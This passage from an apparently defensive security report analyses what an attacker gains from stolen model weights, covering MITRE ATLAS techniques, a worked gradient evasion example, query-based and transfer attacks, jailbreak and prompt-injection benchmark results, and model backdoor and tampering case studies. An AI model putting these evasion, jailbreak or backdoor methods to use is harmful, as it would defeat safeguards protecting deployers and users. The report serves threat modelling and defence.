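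The wording of T0044 leaves the order of events open. MITRE writes that adversaries may gain full access and may then exfiltrate the model. If access comes first, a person who can open the weights file on the vendor's server already has full access before copying it. Exfiltrating the file gives the adversary more privacy and time, because they no longer have to work on a machine that the vendor controls.

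### What an adversary does with it

According to MITRE's description of T0044, an adversary can use an exfiltrated model to craft adversarial data and verify an attack. Both can be done offline, where the victim will find them hard to detect.

An adversary with full access to the target model can craft inputs through White-Box Optimization (T0043.000), which optimises an input against the target directly. MITRE describes the results as "most effective against the target model" but gives no figures. It describes Black-Box Optimization (T0043.001) as generally less effective and needing more queries, but requiring much less access.

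In Verify Attack (T0042), an adversary checks that an attack works before using it, either with a few queries to the live model or with any number of queries to an offline copy. MITRE points out that the adversary may verify an attack once and then use it on many devices that run copies of the same model.

However, having the model does not give an attacker the whole system. In CS0010, the team already had the model file but still tested its inputs on the production system. MITRE does not explain why, but this was a sensible precaution because a live system may clean up its inputs first, combine several models or run a newer version than the stolen one.

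Real attackers have often worked without full access to the model. Of the five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data, ATLAS labels only Manual Modification (T0043.003) as Realized, and it labels White-Box Optimization as Demonstrated. In CS0032, MITRE lists how phishing websites got past a model that looked for imitations of company logos. The most common methods were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). An attacker can do all of these in an image editor without knowing the model's weights. Other parts of the phishing detection system caught the sites that the model missed.

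### A copy and an imitation

An adversary with only query access can try the technique Extract AI Model (T0024.002). They send many inputs to the victim's model, save the outputs, and train a separate model to give the same answers. MITRE calls the result a functional copy, meaning it mimics the original's behaviour and performance. The copy has its own weights, produced by that training.

The toy urgency flag marked a letter as urgent if 2*a* − 3*b* was above zero. An outsider who saw only its decisions might arrive at 4*a* − 6*b*, which flags the same letters with different weights. In a model this simple, an attack that works on the imitation will also work on the original. An imitation of a large language model will match it only approximately, so an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

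MITRE has a separate sub-technique, Black-Box Transfer (T0043.002), for attacks prepared on a surrogate, which it calls a proxy model. The researchers in CS0008 used this method to get past the email security product. They sent many emails through the product, trained a model on the scores in the headers, and learned from that model that words such as "calculation" and "asset" improved a message's score while "unsub" lowered it. They then wrote malicious emails that the real product scored favourably.

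The distinction between exfiltrating a model and extracting it matters less for the owner's finances. Under AI Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004), MITRE treats both kinds of adversary the same way, since either can now use the service without paying for it. MITRE also classes extraction as Realized, unlike full access. It says that adversaries can run large-scale distillation campaigns, which train a model on another model's outputs, through services that resell access to AI models. The reseller mixes traffic from many accounts, which makes the campaign hard to spot.

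An agency reading about a "stolen model" needs to find out whether somebody took the weights file or trained an imitation, because only taking the file gives the adversary full model access (T0044).

### Crafted inputs to language models

The chain has a gap for language models. T0044 covers generative and agentic AI, but its description leads to Craft Adversarial Data, which MITRE lists, along with all its sub-techniques, for predictive AI only. MITRE also lists Evade AI Model for predictive AI only. The chain therefore fits the agency's urgency flag if the flag is a separate classifier, but not the language model that reads a letter and writes a summary.

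MITRE has several other techniques for hostile inputs to language models:

- LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065, Realized), in which an adversary uses what they have learned about the target to write prompts that get past its defences.
- LLM Prompt Injection (T0051, Realized), which includes the direct and indirect forms described earlier.
- LLM Jailbreak (T0054, Realized), which makes a model ignore its safety training or guardrails.
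- LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068, Demonstrated), which hides instructions from people or filters, for example in text the same colour as the background.

Only the jailbreak entry explains how an attacker can use the weights. MITRE writes that adversaries can generate jailbreak prompts by optimising a string of tokens, with either query access or full access to the weights, and it associates full access with open-source models. It also describes adversaries who change the weights to produce an "uncensored" version, a method it says also applies when an adversary gains full access to the target. A thief with the weights of a closed model could use them to optimise jailbreak prompts too.

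Uncensoring a copy of the model does not change the agency's assistant, but an attacker can put an optimised prompt in a letter to the agency. Anyone using ATLAS to plan for stolen language model weights should therefore consider prompt crafting, jailbreaks and prompt injection as steps that could follow T0044, along with the two techniques its description mentions. Verify Attack already applies to generative and agentic AI, so that step does not need changing.

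Adversaries can also test prompts without having the model's weights. In CS0026, researchers attacking Microsoft's Copilot assistant developed their prompts by trial and error on a separate instance of it. In CS0024, another group tested prompts on the public interface to the model behind an email assistant. A separate instance provides some of the benefits of an offline copy, but the provider could in principle see the attempts.

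### Exposed registries and other cases of full access

At least three case studies in MITRE's file include T0044 as a step. The largest is CS0028, in which researchers at the security company Trend Micro looked for exposed container registries. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and a registry stores these images for an organisation's servers to fetch.

The researchers used search tools and indexes of internet services to find more than 8,000 private registries that anyone could reach. About 70% also allowed outsiders to write to them. Without logging in, the researchers downloaded over 20,000 images, totalling several terabytes, from misconfigured registries. The images contained 1,453 different AI models, and MITRE records this as full access. They included models for recognising faces, identity documents and objects, and for language tasks.

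The rest of the case study describes what an adversary could have done. They could have kept the stolen models. They could also have changed a model's weights or architecture, put the altered model into an image with the original's name and tag, and uploaded it to the registry. The owner's automated systems might then have installed the altered model, and the changes would have made it misclassify inputs. MITRE labels this final step Evade AI Model, although the adversary causes the errors by tampering with the model rather than by crafting an input against the original.

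CS0013 and CS0027 also involve tampering. In CS0013, researchers extracted models from Android apps on the Google Play store, which gave them full access "albeit in compiled, binary form". They added a small network that recognises a chosen visual trigger and, when it appears, replaces the model's answer with one they chose. To train this network, they needed only a general set of images and a few photographs of the trigger. They had to be able to edit the model file, but did not need to calculate anything from its weights. To attack real users, an adversary would have to get the altered app onto those users' phones.

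In CS0027, a researcher registered an account in a company's name on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Employees mistook the account for their employer's and uploaded private models to it. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change all of them. The researcher put malware into a model and uploaded it again, so that the malware would run when somebody loaded the model.

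These cases are good evidence that organisations leave models where outsiders can copy them, but weaker evidence about the danger to a deployer whose own model remains intact, because in all three the harm to users depends on replacing or altering the model they run. CS0010 includes the offline preparation that MITRE describes in its definition of T0044, but it doesn't have the T0044 label. The agency could respond to CS0028 by checking that nobody has changed its model, but this wouldn't protect it against a carefully written letter.

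### Mitigations after a theft

Several mitigations make it harder to obtain the weights. MITRE recommends access controls on model registries and limits on internal access to production models (M0005), as well as encryption of models and other sensitive data (M0012). It also suggests serving models from the cloud instead of putting them on devices that an adversary can take apart (M0017). The M0017 entry uses "gray-box" for an adversary with access to the preprocessing methods, a narrower meaning than NIST's. After a theft, all these measures can still protect the next model, but they cannot recover the stolen copy.

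Other mitigations depend on seeing the adversary at work, and these lose much of their value when the adversary has full model access. Limiting the number of queries (M0004) slows down an adversary who has to learn about the model by querying it. MITRE acknowledges in the entry that this may not help against attacks that need few requests or are run on an offline model. Logging inputs and outputs (M0024) remains useful, but the log will contain only the finished attack and none of the attempts that led up to it.

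A defender can still act on an adversarial input when it arrives. For predictive AI, MITRE recommends detectors for adversarial inputs (M0015), processing that removes suspicious alterations (M0010) and ensembles of different models (M0006). A thief who stole one model in an ensemble still has to fool the others, although an attack on one model sometimes works on another. MITRE also advises testing input processing against adversaries who adapt to it. This testing matters more after a theft, because the thief may have taken the preprocessing code along with the model.

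Someone who steals a language model's weights also gets the results of its safety training (M0022), but not necessarily the guardrails (M0020) around the model. MITRE recommends using safety training and guardrails together.

The most dependable measures after a theft limit what the assistant can do when an attack succeeds. MITRE advises giving agents only the permissions they need (M0026) and having a person approve consequential actions (M0029). It also recommends restricting tool use once untrusted data enters the model's input (M0030). Every letter from the public is untrusted data, so the agency would have to apply this last measure to nearly everything the assistant reads. The agency might let the assistant suggest an office on its own but require a clerk's approval before it forwards a file. This would slow some of the work, but the protection would not depend on keeping the weights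 secret.

Checksums (M0014) deal with the kind of attack in CS0028. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if somebody alters the file. The agency or its vendor can use one to confirm that the installed model is the original. Checksums can't reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves its checksum unchanged.

None of the 33 mitigations numbered M0004 to M0036 specifically addresses what a deployer should do when it learns that someone else has a copy of the model, such as whether to replace the model or suspend some of its functions. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques, does not fill this gap, because it relates attacks to defences through artifacts (files and other digital objects), and MITRE has not yet defined any for T0044.

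### The AI Red Team mitigation

On 21 July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation called AI Red Team (M0035). MITRE recommends recurring, authorised exercises before deployment and throughout operation. These should cover the complete system: the model, its data and tools, the software around it, and the people who work with it. MITRE divides an exercise into three phases.

In the planning phase, the team documents the system and its uses, agrees on rules for the exercise, and develops a threat model. The team must define the adversary's "objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources, and constraints". It then uses ATLAS to select relevant behaviour, ranks the possible attacks by likelihood and severity, and sets criteria for success.

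During the exercise, the team uses both automated attacks and human testers, who can adapt to the defences they meet. It records what it did and how the system responded. Afterwards, it reports successful and unsuccessful attacks, notes any gaps in the threat model, and retests whatever the owners have fixed. MITRE advises repeating the process when the system or the threats change.

This list separates access from knowledge, which is useful in planning for stolen weights. The agency could specify an adversary who knows all the weights but can reach the assistant only by sending letters. One team could play that adversary, and a second team could have the same access without the weights. The difference in their results would show how much the agency was relying on the weights staying secret. The agency would need the vendor's help to give the first team the weights, unless they were already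 public.

However, MITRE does not tell teams to include such an adversary. A team could judge theft unlikely, rank it low and never test for it, and still follow M0035 correctly. A team's choice may also depend on which exercises people already know how to run. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios MITRE and its partners developed for emulating attacks on AI systems included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which a tester can attempt with only ordinary access to the chatbot.

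## What knowing the weights adds to an attack

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to alter an input to change the output most. Anyone else has to query the model, practise on a substitute model or guess. For image classifiers, researchers can measure this advantage fairly well, and it has shrunk as query methods have improved. It is harder to measure for language models, because nobody has found a reliable way to turn the weights into better prompts.

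### The projected gradient method

The standard white-box evasion attack is projected gradient descent. In each round, the attacker moves the input a little in the most helpful direction, then cancels any part of the move that goes beyond a set limit:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₜ − η · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ)) ]

- *x*ₜ is the input after *t* rounds, and *x*₀ is the original.
- *L* is the attacker's loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Calculating it requires the weights, which stay fixed.
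- ∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ) is the gradient, which lists how fast *L* changes as each feature of the input changes.
- "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so that features move by the same amount however steep the gradient is.
- η is the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the attacker wants *L* to fall.
- Π is the projection. If no feature may end up more than ε from its original value, Π cuts any larger change back to ε.

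The limit keeps the altered input close to the original. In an image, a small ε can make the change invisible to a person.

Take a classifier with three features that flags any input with a score above zero. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and it adds a constant, or bias, of −0.5. The input (1, 1, 2) gets a score of

2·1 − 1·1 + 0.5·2 − 0.5 = 1.5

so the classifier flags it. The attacker wants a score below zero and can use the score itself as *L*. Its gradient is simply the list of weights. With η and ε both at 0.5, the attacker lowers the first and third features by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, moving each one against the sign of its weight. The new input is (0.5, 1.5, 1.5), and its score is

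2·0.5 − 1·1.5 + 0.5·1.5 − 0.5 = −0.25

The classifier will no longer flag it, and the attacker has not sent any queries. Of the eight ways to move the three features up or down by 0.5 each, only this one takes the score below zero.

The score fell by 1.75, which is 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 1 + 0.5). This sum grows with the number of features, which helps explain why tiny changes can fool an image classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier had a weight of size 0.01 for each number, moving every number by 0.01 in the right direction would change the score by about 15.

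One step is enough here because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker recalculates it each round. Repeated steps can also push a feature past the limit, which the projection Π corrects. Two steps of 0.3 in the same direction would move a feature by 0.6, and Π would bring it back to 0.5.

### The same attack through queries

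Suppose the attacker lacks the weights but can submit inputs and see the scores. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is by one-sided differences. The attacker queries the original input, then raises one feature at a time, querying again each time. In the example, the original scores 1.5. Raising the first feature by 0.1 gives 1.7, raising the second gives 1.4, and raising the third gives 1.55. Dividing each change in the score by 0.1 gives an estimate of (2, −1, 0.5).

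The estimate took four queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. Because the model is linear, the attacker has also recovered its weights and can work out the bias by subtraction. With a neural network, the estimate would hold only near the input the attacker tested.

The same method needs 150,529 queries to estimate one gradient for the 224 by 224 image, so ten rounds would take about 1.5 million. An attacker with the weights can compute the exact gradient each round, using roughly as much computation as running the model a few times.

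If the service returns only labels, one-sided differences usually yield nothing. All four queries in the example would return "flagged", so the attacker would not know which change had helped.

Better methods need considerably fewer queries. Attacks that use the model's scores can change many features at once in random patterns and see which patterns help, instead of testing features one at a time. Because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, these attacks can also treat a block of pixels as one feature. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) reports up to 80% fewer queries than the best earlier methods when the attacker can make only a few.

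Decision-based attacks use only the label the model returns. An early one, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input that already gets the label the attacker wants and takes random steps towards the original input, rejecting any step that loses the label. A later method, HopSkipJumpAttack, estimates the gradient at the boundary between labels. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) reports that HopSkipJumpAttack still takes more than 10,000 queries to keep the change to the input small.

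Shukla and colleagues' own attack uses only labels and up to 1,000 queries. In one illustration, it searches 972 numbers that describe broad, smooth patterns, rather than all 150,528 numbers in the image, and then converts the result into a full-sized change. After each query, the attacker updates a statistical estimate of which patterns look promising and uses it to choose the next query. They report success rates two to ten times those of the best existing methods, with 10 to 20 times fewer queries.

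Vassilev and colleagues cite work on Bayesian optimisation for their figure of typically under 1,000 queries. That many queries may not defeat every classifier on every input. Experiments of this kind count an attack as a failure if it uses up its query budget without changing the label, so the success rate matters as much as the number of queries. Still, someone attacking an image classifier without the weights may need about a thousand queries rather than the 150,000 estimated for the simplest method.

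### Attacks prepared on another model

A transfer attack can avoid querying the target. The attacker runs the white-box calculation on a surrogate model and uses the result against the target. In the three-feature example, any linear surrogate whose weights have the same signs as the real ones will produce the same change. A surrogate with weights of (1.7, −0.6, 0.9) would work, even though all three weights differ from the real ones.

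A sign error is more serious. If the surrogate had a positive second weight, the attacker would lower the second feature instead of raising it, and the target's score would fall only to 0.75. Even a sign error in the third weight, the smallest of the three, would leave the score at 0.25, and the classifier would still flag the input.

Attackers get surrogates mainly by querying the target and training a model on its answers, or by training or collecting several models without contacting the target. Querying produces a model fitted to the target but may alert the victim. Shukla and colleagues list three drawbacks of transferring attacks from a surrogate: the surrogate may be expensive to train, success often depends on how closely it resembles the target, and the attacks tend to succeed less often than those that use the target's own gradient.

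According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Some perturbations transfer unusually well. Researchers have found single "universal" perturbations that make a classifier mislabel most images, and these also work to some extent on networks with other architectures. An attacker can compute one offline and use it on many inputs.

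Someone with the target's weights does not have to worry about resemblance, at least while the victim keeps using the same model.

### Gradients, private trials and logs

An attacker who steals the weights gets exact gradients, can run as many trials as their own hardware allows, and leaves no record of those trials in the victim's logs. Attackers without the weights can have some of these advantages.

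| Attacker's position | Gradient of the target | Limit on trials | Who could log the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | exact | own hardware | nobody else |
| Uses a public model as a surrogate | approximate | own hardware | nobody else |
| Trains a surrogate on the target's answers | approximate | own hardware, after the initial queries | whoever runs the target, for the initial queries |
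| Queries the target and sees scores | estimated | service's limits | whoever runs the target |
| Queries the target and sees labels | estimated near the boundary | service's limits | whoever runs the target |

In the last three rows, someone other than the deployer may run the target. If the company from the earlier example practises through its own account with the agency's vendor, the vendor can log the attempts but the agency cannot.

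Exact gradients are the most studied benefit of having the weights, but they are not always useful. Some defences make the model's output change in abrupt steps or add randomness, so the gradient no longer shows the attacker how to change the input. This effect is known as obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways round it, which defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. One of them replaces the part of the calculation that gives unhelpful gradients with a smooth approximation.

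The weights help even an attacker who never calculates a gradient, because the attacker can run the model privately on their own machines and use every query-based method without a limit on queries. Random search, automated rewriting and patient human testers all work better with more attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known gradient method for language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each step to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. That comes to 256,000 queries. A vendor would probably notice this many strange requests from one account. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model would only have to pay for the computing time.

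Nasr and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on attacks needing a lot of computation. They think a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not provide the kind of security that cryptographers get from hard computations.

### What the attacker still lacks

A stolen copy of the model does not give the attacker a way to deliver the altered input. The attacker would still have to get a document into the system, as in the earlier case of an assistant on a closed network.

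The attacker must also be able to make the calculated change. If the features in the example were word counts, the attacker could not change a letter by half a word, but could still use the weights to see that removing one word of the first kind lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, makes the point that gradients can guide changes to a program's features, provided that the attacker can build a working program with those features. For a road sign or a face, the change must also work in different lighting and from different distances and angles.

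In a real system, an attacker's input usually has to get past other parts besides the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer learns little from any one message.

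Someone who stole only the deep-learning model from that stack might never get an input as far as the model they had studied.

### Why gradients help less with language models

For image classifiers, gradient methods that need little computation have broken defences more reliably than people can. Nasr and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that researchers then expected the same of language models and were disappointed. The automated attacks were slow, needed a lot of computation and were difficult to tune, and skilled people routinely did better.

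Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because an attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. The attacker can calculate a gradient for the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, but the ideal point it indicates usually lies between real tokens, and moving to the nearest real one may lose the benefit. A small change in wording can also alter the model's response in ways that the gradient did not predict. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

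"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It distinguishes three levels of access: white-box, where the attacker has the architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients; black-box with scores; and black-box with only the finished text. For each defence, it used the attack judged most likely to succeed. Most of the defences were beaten more than 90% of the time, although their developers had mostly reported rates near zero.

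Gradient attacks contributed little to this result. Nasr and colleagues used one against only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. It succeeded 96% of the time, and a reinforcement-learning attack, in which a language model learns from the target's responses, succeeded 98% of the time. They used automated search and human testers against eight of the other defences, and reinforcement learning against the remaining three.

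The RPO result is weak evidence that white-box access adds nothing, because both attacks succeeded nearly every time, which left little room for one to beat the other. The gradient attack was also the standard version of GCG, which the researchers did not redesign for this defence. A stronger defence or a better gradient method could produce a different result. The RPO result does show that an attacker did not need the weights to defeat the defence tested.

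The search attack also worked against four filters when it received each filter's confidence score and verdict but no gradients. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's proprietary Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and did even better, together defeating every challenge. On a selected subset of the scenarios, they succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for the search attack. This compares a crowd's combined efforts with one program, so it is weak evidence of what a single tester would achieve. But a group of experts is a fair model of a well-staffed attacker, and the participants had only limited feedback from the system.

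One of the experiments measured how much it helps an attacker to know the defence, rather than the weights. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute instruction and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information on how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full details of the published method and its implementation. For the agency, a leaked description of its filters could therefore matter as much as leaked weights, or more.

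### Comparing white-box, transfer and query-only attacks

Other recent studies also suggest that attackers can do well without the target's weights, but few of them isolate what the weights add. *VERA* (2025) introduces a query-only method for producing jailbreaks. It claims the best results in a comparison that includes white-box attacks on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The team that developed the method also ran the comparison, which shows at most that a good query-only attack can beat the white-box attacks available at the time.

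*SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", tested 16 query-only attacks under the same conditions. Without defences, the attacks succeeded on average 26.5% of the time against black-box models and 36.8% against white-box models. With defences, the rates were 11.3% and 20.8%.

This gap must come from the models or the test conditions, not from white-box access, because the same 16 attacks were used in both groups and none of them used the weights. The groups did not differ detectably on another measure, which the review calls induced harmfulness.

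The same review gives a reason to be careful with all such comparisons. One attack uses an assistant model to write its prompts, and changing only the assistant raised the attack's success rate against the small open model Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. Some apparent advantages of one category of attack over another also reversed when the reviewers left out a single method. Choices like these could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points between "white-box" and "black-box" attacks.

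Some attacks transfer between models better than others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections against AI agents that use websites. Injections that hijacked a task on GPT-5 also hijacked it on another model 82.5% of the time on average, and up to 90% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the rate was only 39.1%.

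GPT-5 was the hardest of the models to hijack, and injections that worked on it tended to work on less resistant models too. An attacker without the target's weights might therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model they can query. However, the 82.5% counts only injections that worked on GPT-5, so it is not the chance that a new injection will work on another model.

Attacks also transferred well in *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025), which describes code written to mislead language models that review software. Examples made with GPT-4o consistently fooled Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash too. The paper calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows which model the victim uses, even though GPT-4o's weights are not public and the attack does not use them. Under that definition, the company could be a white-box attacker if the agency's contract notices named the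 model.

On the other hand, *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that prompts designed to use up a service's capacity by making a model produce extremely long answers had limited transfer. The prompts came from a small Llama model trained partly on DeepSeek's data. They worked well on models fine-tuned on the same dataset, but transferred poorly even to many models of the same family and were largely ineffective against unfamiliar models. For this kind of attack, a copy of the target model would be much more useful than a copy of a similar one.

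Attackers can also prepare prompts on an open model and use them on a closed one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes attackers who know the target's internals from its threat model, but still tests defences against such prompts. A test against "black-box attackers" may therefore include prompts made with white-box access to another model.

Together, these studies make it likely that a thief who wants to attack a language model will gain less from computing gradients than from practicing attacks in private. None of them compares two otherwise equal teams with the same target, time and tools, where only one team has the weights, so nobody can yet quantify how much the weights help.

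### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Some security researchers doubt that knowing the weights matters in practice. At a seminar in Germany in July 2022, participants from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom had attended, set out to check whether that was true. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, also co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

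They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and abuses, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep learning phishing detector sends a web page to human analysts when its classification is uncertain.

From this material, the researchers picked 100 pages that had been altered to evade the detector. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages at 4,600, while the researchers reported about 9,000 for July 2022 alone in their slides. The phishers had used simple, decades-old image editing techniques, like those in MITRE's phishing case study, rather than optimisation.

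Cases of identity fraud follow the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. In a later case, a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

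Apruzzese and colleagues explain this behaviour by arguing that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the least effort. Research papers usually measure effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

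*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, similarly reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The team attributes much of this to attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts of a system, which a calculation on the model alone would not reveal.

However, this evidence can miss successful attacks. The phishing sample contained pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page optimised well enough for the detector to pass it with confidence would not have gone to the analysts. Incident databases also contain only attacks that someone noticed and reported. An attack prepared offline on stolen weights is among the least likely to be recognised for what it is. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

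### A state service with a stolen model

Phishers' behavior is also a poor guide to what a state intelligence service would do. A phisher sends out thousands of pages and needs only a few to work, so a single failure matters little. A service that wants a particular document misfiled, or a particular warning missed, may have only one chance and good reason to avoid attention. It would value a method it could test in private, even if the method took months.

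The argument from cost also changes once the service has the weights. Stealing them may have been difficult and expensive, but that money is already spent. Calculating a gradient on the copy adds little expense, while sending thousands of queries to the live system remains risky. An attacker who always chooses the method with the least expense and risk could therefore sensibly use the gradient here, although the same reasoning leads a phisher to avoid it.

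Some versions of the realism objection assume that no one has stolen the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because real attackers lack white-box access, outsiders cannot query the detectors, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. A stolen copy gives attackers white-box access and a model they can query for practice. The constraints on features remain, because attackers still have to produce traffic that works.

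This reply is based on reasoning about incentives, and no public incident confirms it. A state service might also use simple methods when they are good enough, and the results for language models suggest they often would be. But it could try those methods on the stolen copy too. Its staff could write prompts by hand, test them on the copy and send only the one that worked, without calculating a gradient.

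Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common. An agency worried mainly about fraud could reasonably start with such defences, including query limits and hidden filter rules. But query limits would do little against a foreign service that practises on its own copy of the model.

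## How each scheme classifies an attacker who holds stolen weights

Suppose the vendor took its general-purpose base model, fine-tuned it on several years of letters that the agency's clerks had sorted, and built the document assistant on the result. The company that wants its complaint to go astray might then hold any of four things:

- (a) the base model, but not the fine-tuned version
- (b) the exact weights that the assistant runs on, along with the architecture
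- (c) those weights, the system prompt and a copy of the filters
- (d) all of that and the training data

NIST's six descriptions of full knowledge produce three different sets of answers, so the table groups them.

| Attacker holds | NIST 2.1.4 (general), 2.3.1 (poisoning) | NIST 2.2.1 (evasion), 2.4.2 and 2.4.3 (privacy) | NIST 3.1.3 (generative AI) | ATLAS | Attacker still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
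| (a) Base model | gray-box | gray-box | gray-box | has an artifact to use as a proxy model | fine-tuned weights, system prompt, filters, retrieval data, tools, training data |
| (b) Deployed weights | gray-box | white-box | probably white-box | Full AI Model Access (T0044) | system prompt, filters, retrieval data, tools, training data |
| (c) Weights, prompt and filters | gray-box | white-box | white-box | T0044, plus the system prompt (T0069.002) | retrieval data, tools, training data |
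| (d) All of that and the training data | white-box | white-box | white-box | as in (c), plus a dataset | retrieval data, tools |

An attacker with the exact weights can count as white-box or gray-box, depending on which passage the reader applies. In ATLAS, this attacker has full model access and can optimise inputs directly against the target, which makes them a white-box attacker in the ordinary sense. In NIST's general section, one example of a gray-box attacker is someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

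NIST's paragraph on generative AI suggests the opposite classification, because the weights are the only component it mentions. Vassilev and colleagues also kept their remark about "ready white-box access" to open models in the 2025 edition, which supports this reading. The entry in the table is marked "probably" because the paragraph also requires full knowledge of the system, and a thief with only the weights has not seen the agency's prompt or filters.

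The ATLAS entry is not perfectly clear either. MITRE's definition of full access includes the class ontology, which here is the list of offices. If the assistant gets that list from the system prompt, the weights file will not contain it, though the attacker could probably find it on the agency's website.

### Which attacks need the training data

An attacker with the exact weights does not need the training data to misroute a complaint, whether they calculate gradients, run private trials or optimise a jailbreak prompt.

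In a privacy attack, the attacker wants to learn about the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a widely used method of membership inference, which relies on the tendency of models to make smaller errors on records they trained on. The attacker calculates the model's error on a record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold. Someone with the assistant's weights could try this on a particular person's complaint if they had its text. The threshold is usually the average error on the training examples, which an outsider would have to estimate. Another method, which trains thousands of "shadow" models for comparison, requires many samples from a similar source but not the actual records.

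A thief who took only the weights might also recover part of the training dataset later. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that reconstructed training examples from the parameters of a neural network with two output classes, and a later extension to networks with more classes. These networks were classifiers, so the result is more relevant to a separate urgency flag than to a large language model.

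Knowing the training data matters most for poisoning, at least to an attacker who calculates the most damaging examples in advance. Cruder methods, such as adding mislabeled examples, do not require it. Both approaches require the vendor to retrain on material the attacker can influence, which is quite plausible for this assistant because it is trained on letters from the public. The company could write letters for the next archive but could not choose how the clerks label them. NIST calls poisoning under this constraint clean-label poisoning.

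The missing training data makes no difference to most of what a thief could do to a deployed model, so NIST's evasion wording is the better guide for those attacks. If an agency's contract required resistance to white-box attackers and cited the general definition in section 2.1.4, the vendor could argue that a thief who had copied only the weights was not a white-box attacker.

### How well attacks on a base model work on its descendants

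An attacker may be able to download the base model without stealing it. MITRE notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on additional private data, and that knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a more realistic proxy model.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well jailbreaks prepared on a base model work on fine-tuned versions of it. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks, including following general instructions, programming and mathematics, and then tested 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which base model the target came from but could not query the target.

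The averages below are simple means of their results for the eight models.

| Method | What the attacker had | Lowest and highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradient-based) | fine-tuned weights | 29.6%, 70.2% | 49.8% |
| GCG | base weights | 9.4%, 39.6% | 21.9% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | fine-tuned weights | 7.0%, 100% | 60.3% |
| AutoDAN | base weights | 2.8%, 78.6% | 37.3% |
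| Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), their own | base weights and other fine-tuned versions | 62.6%, 89.0% | 75.9% |
| Request in another language | no model | 11.0%, 25.4% | 17.1% |

With only the base weights, GCG kept about a third to just over half of its success rate, depending on the model. On average it did only slightly better than translating the request into another language, and on the larger Llama 2 model it did worse.

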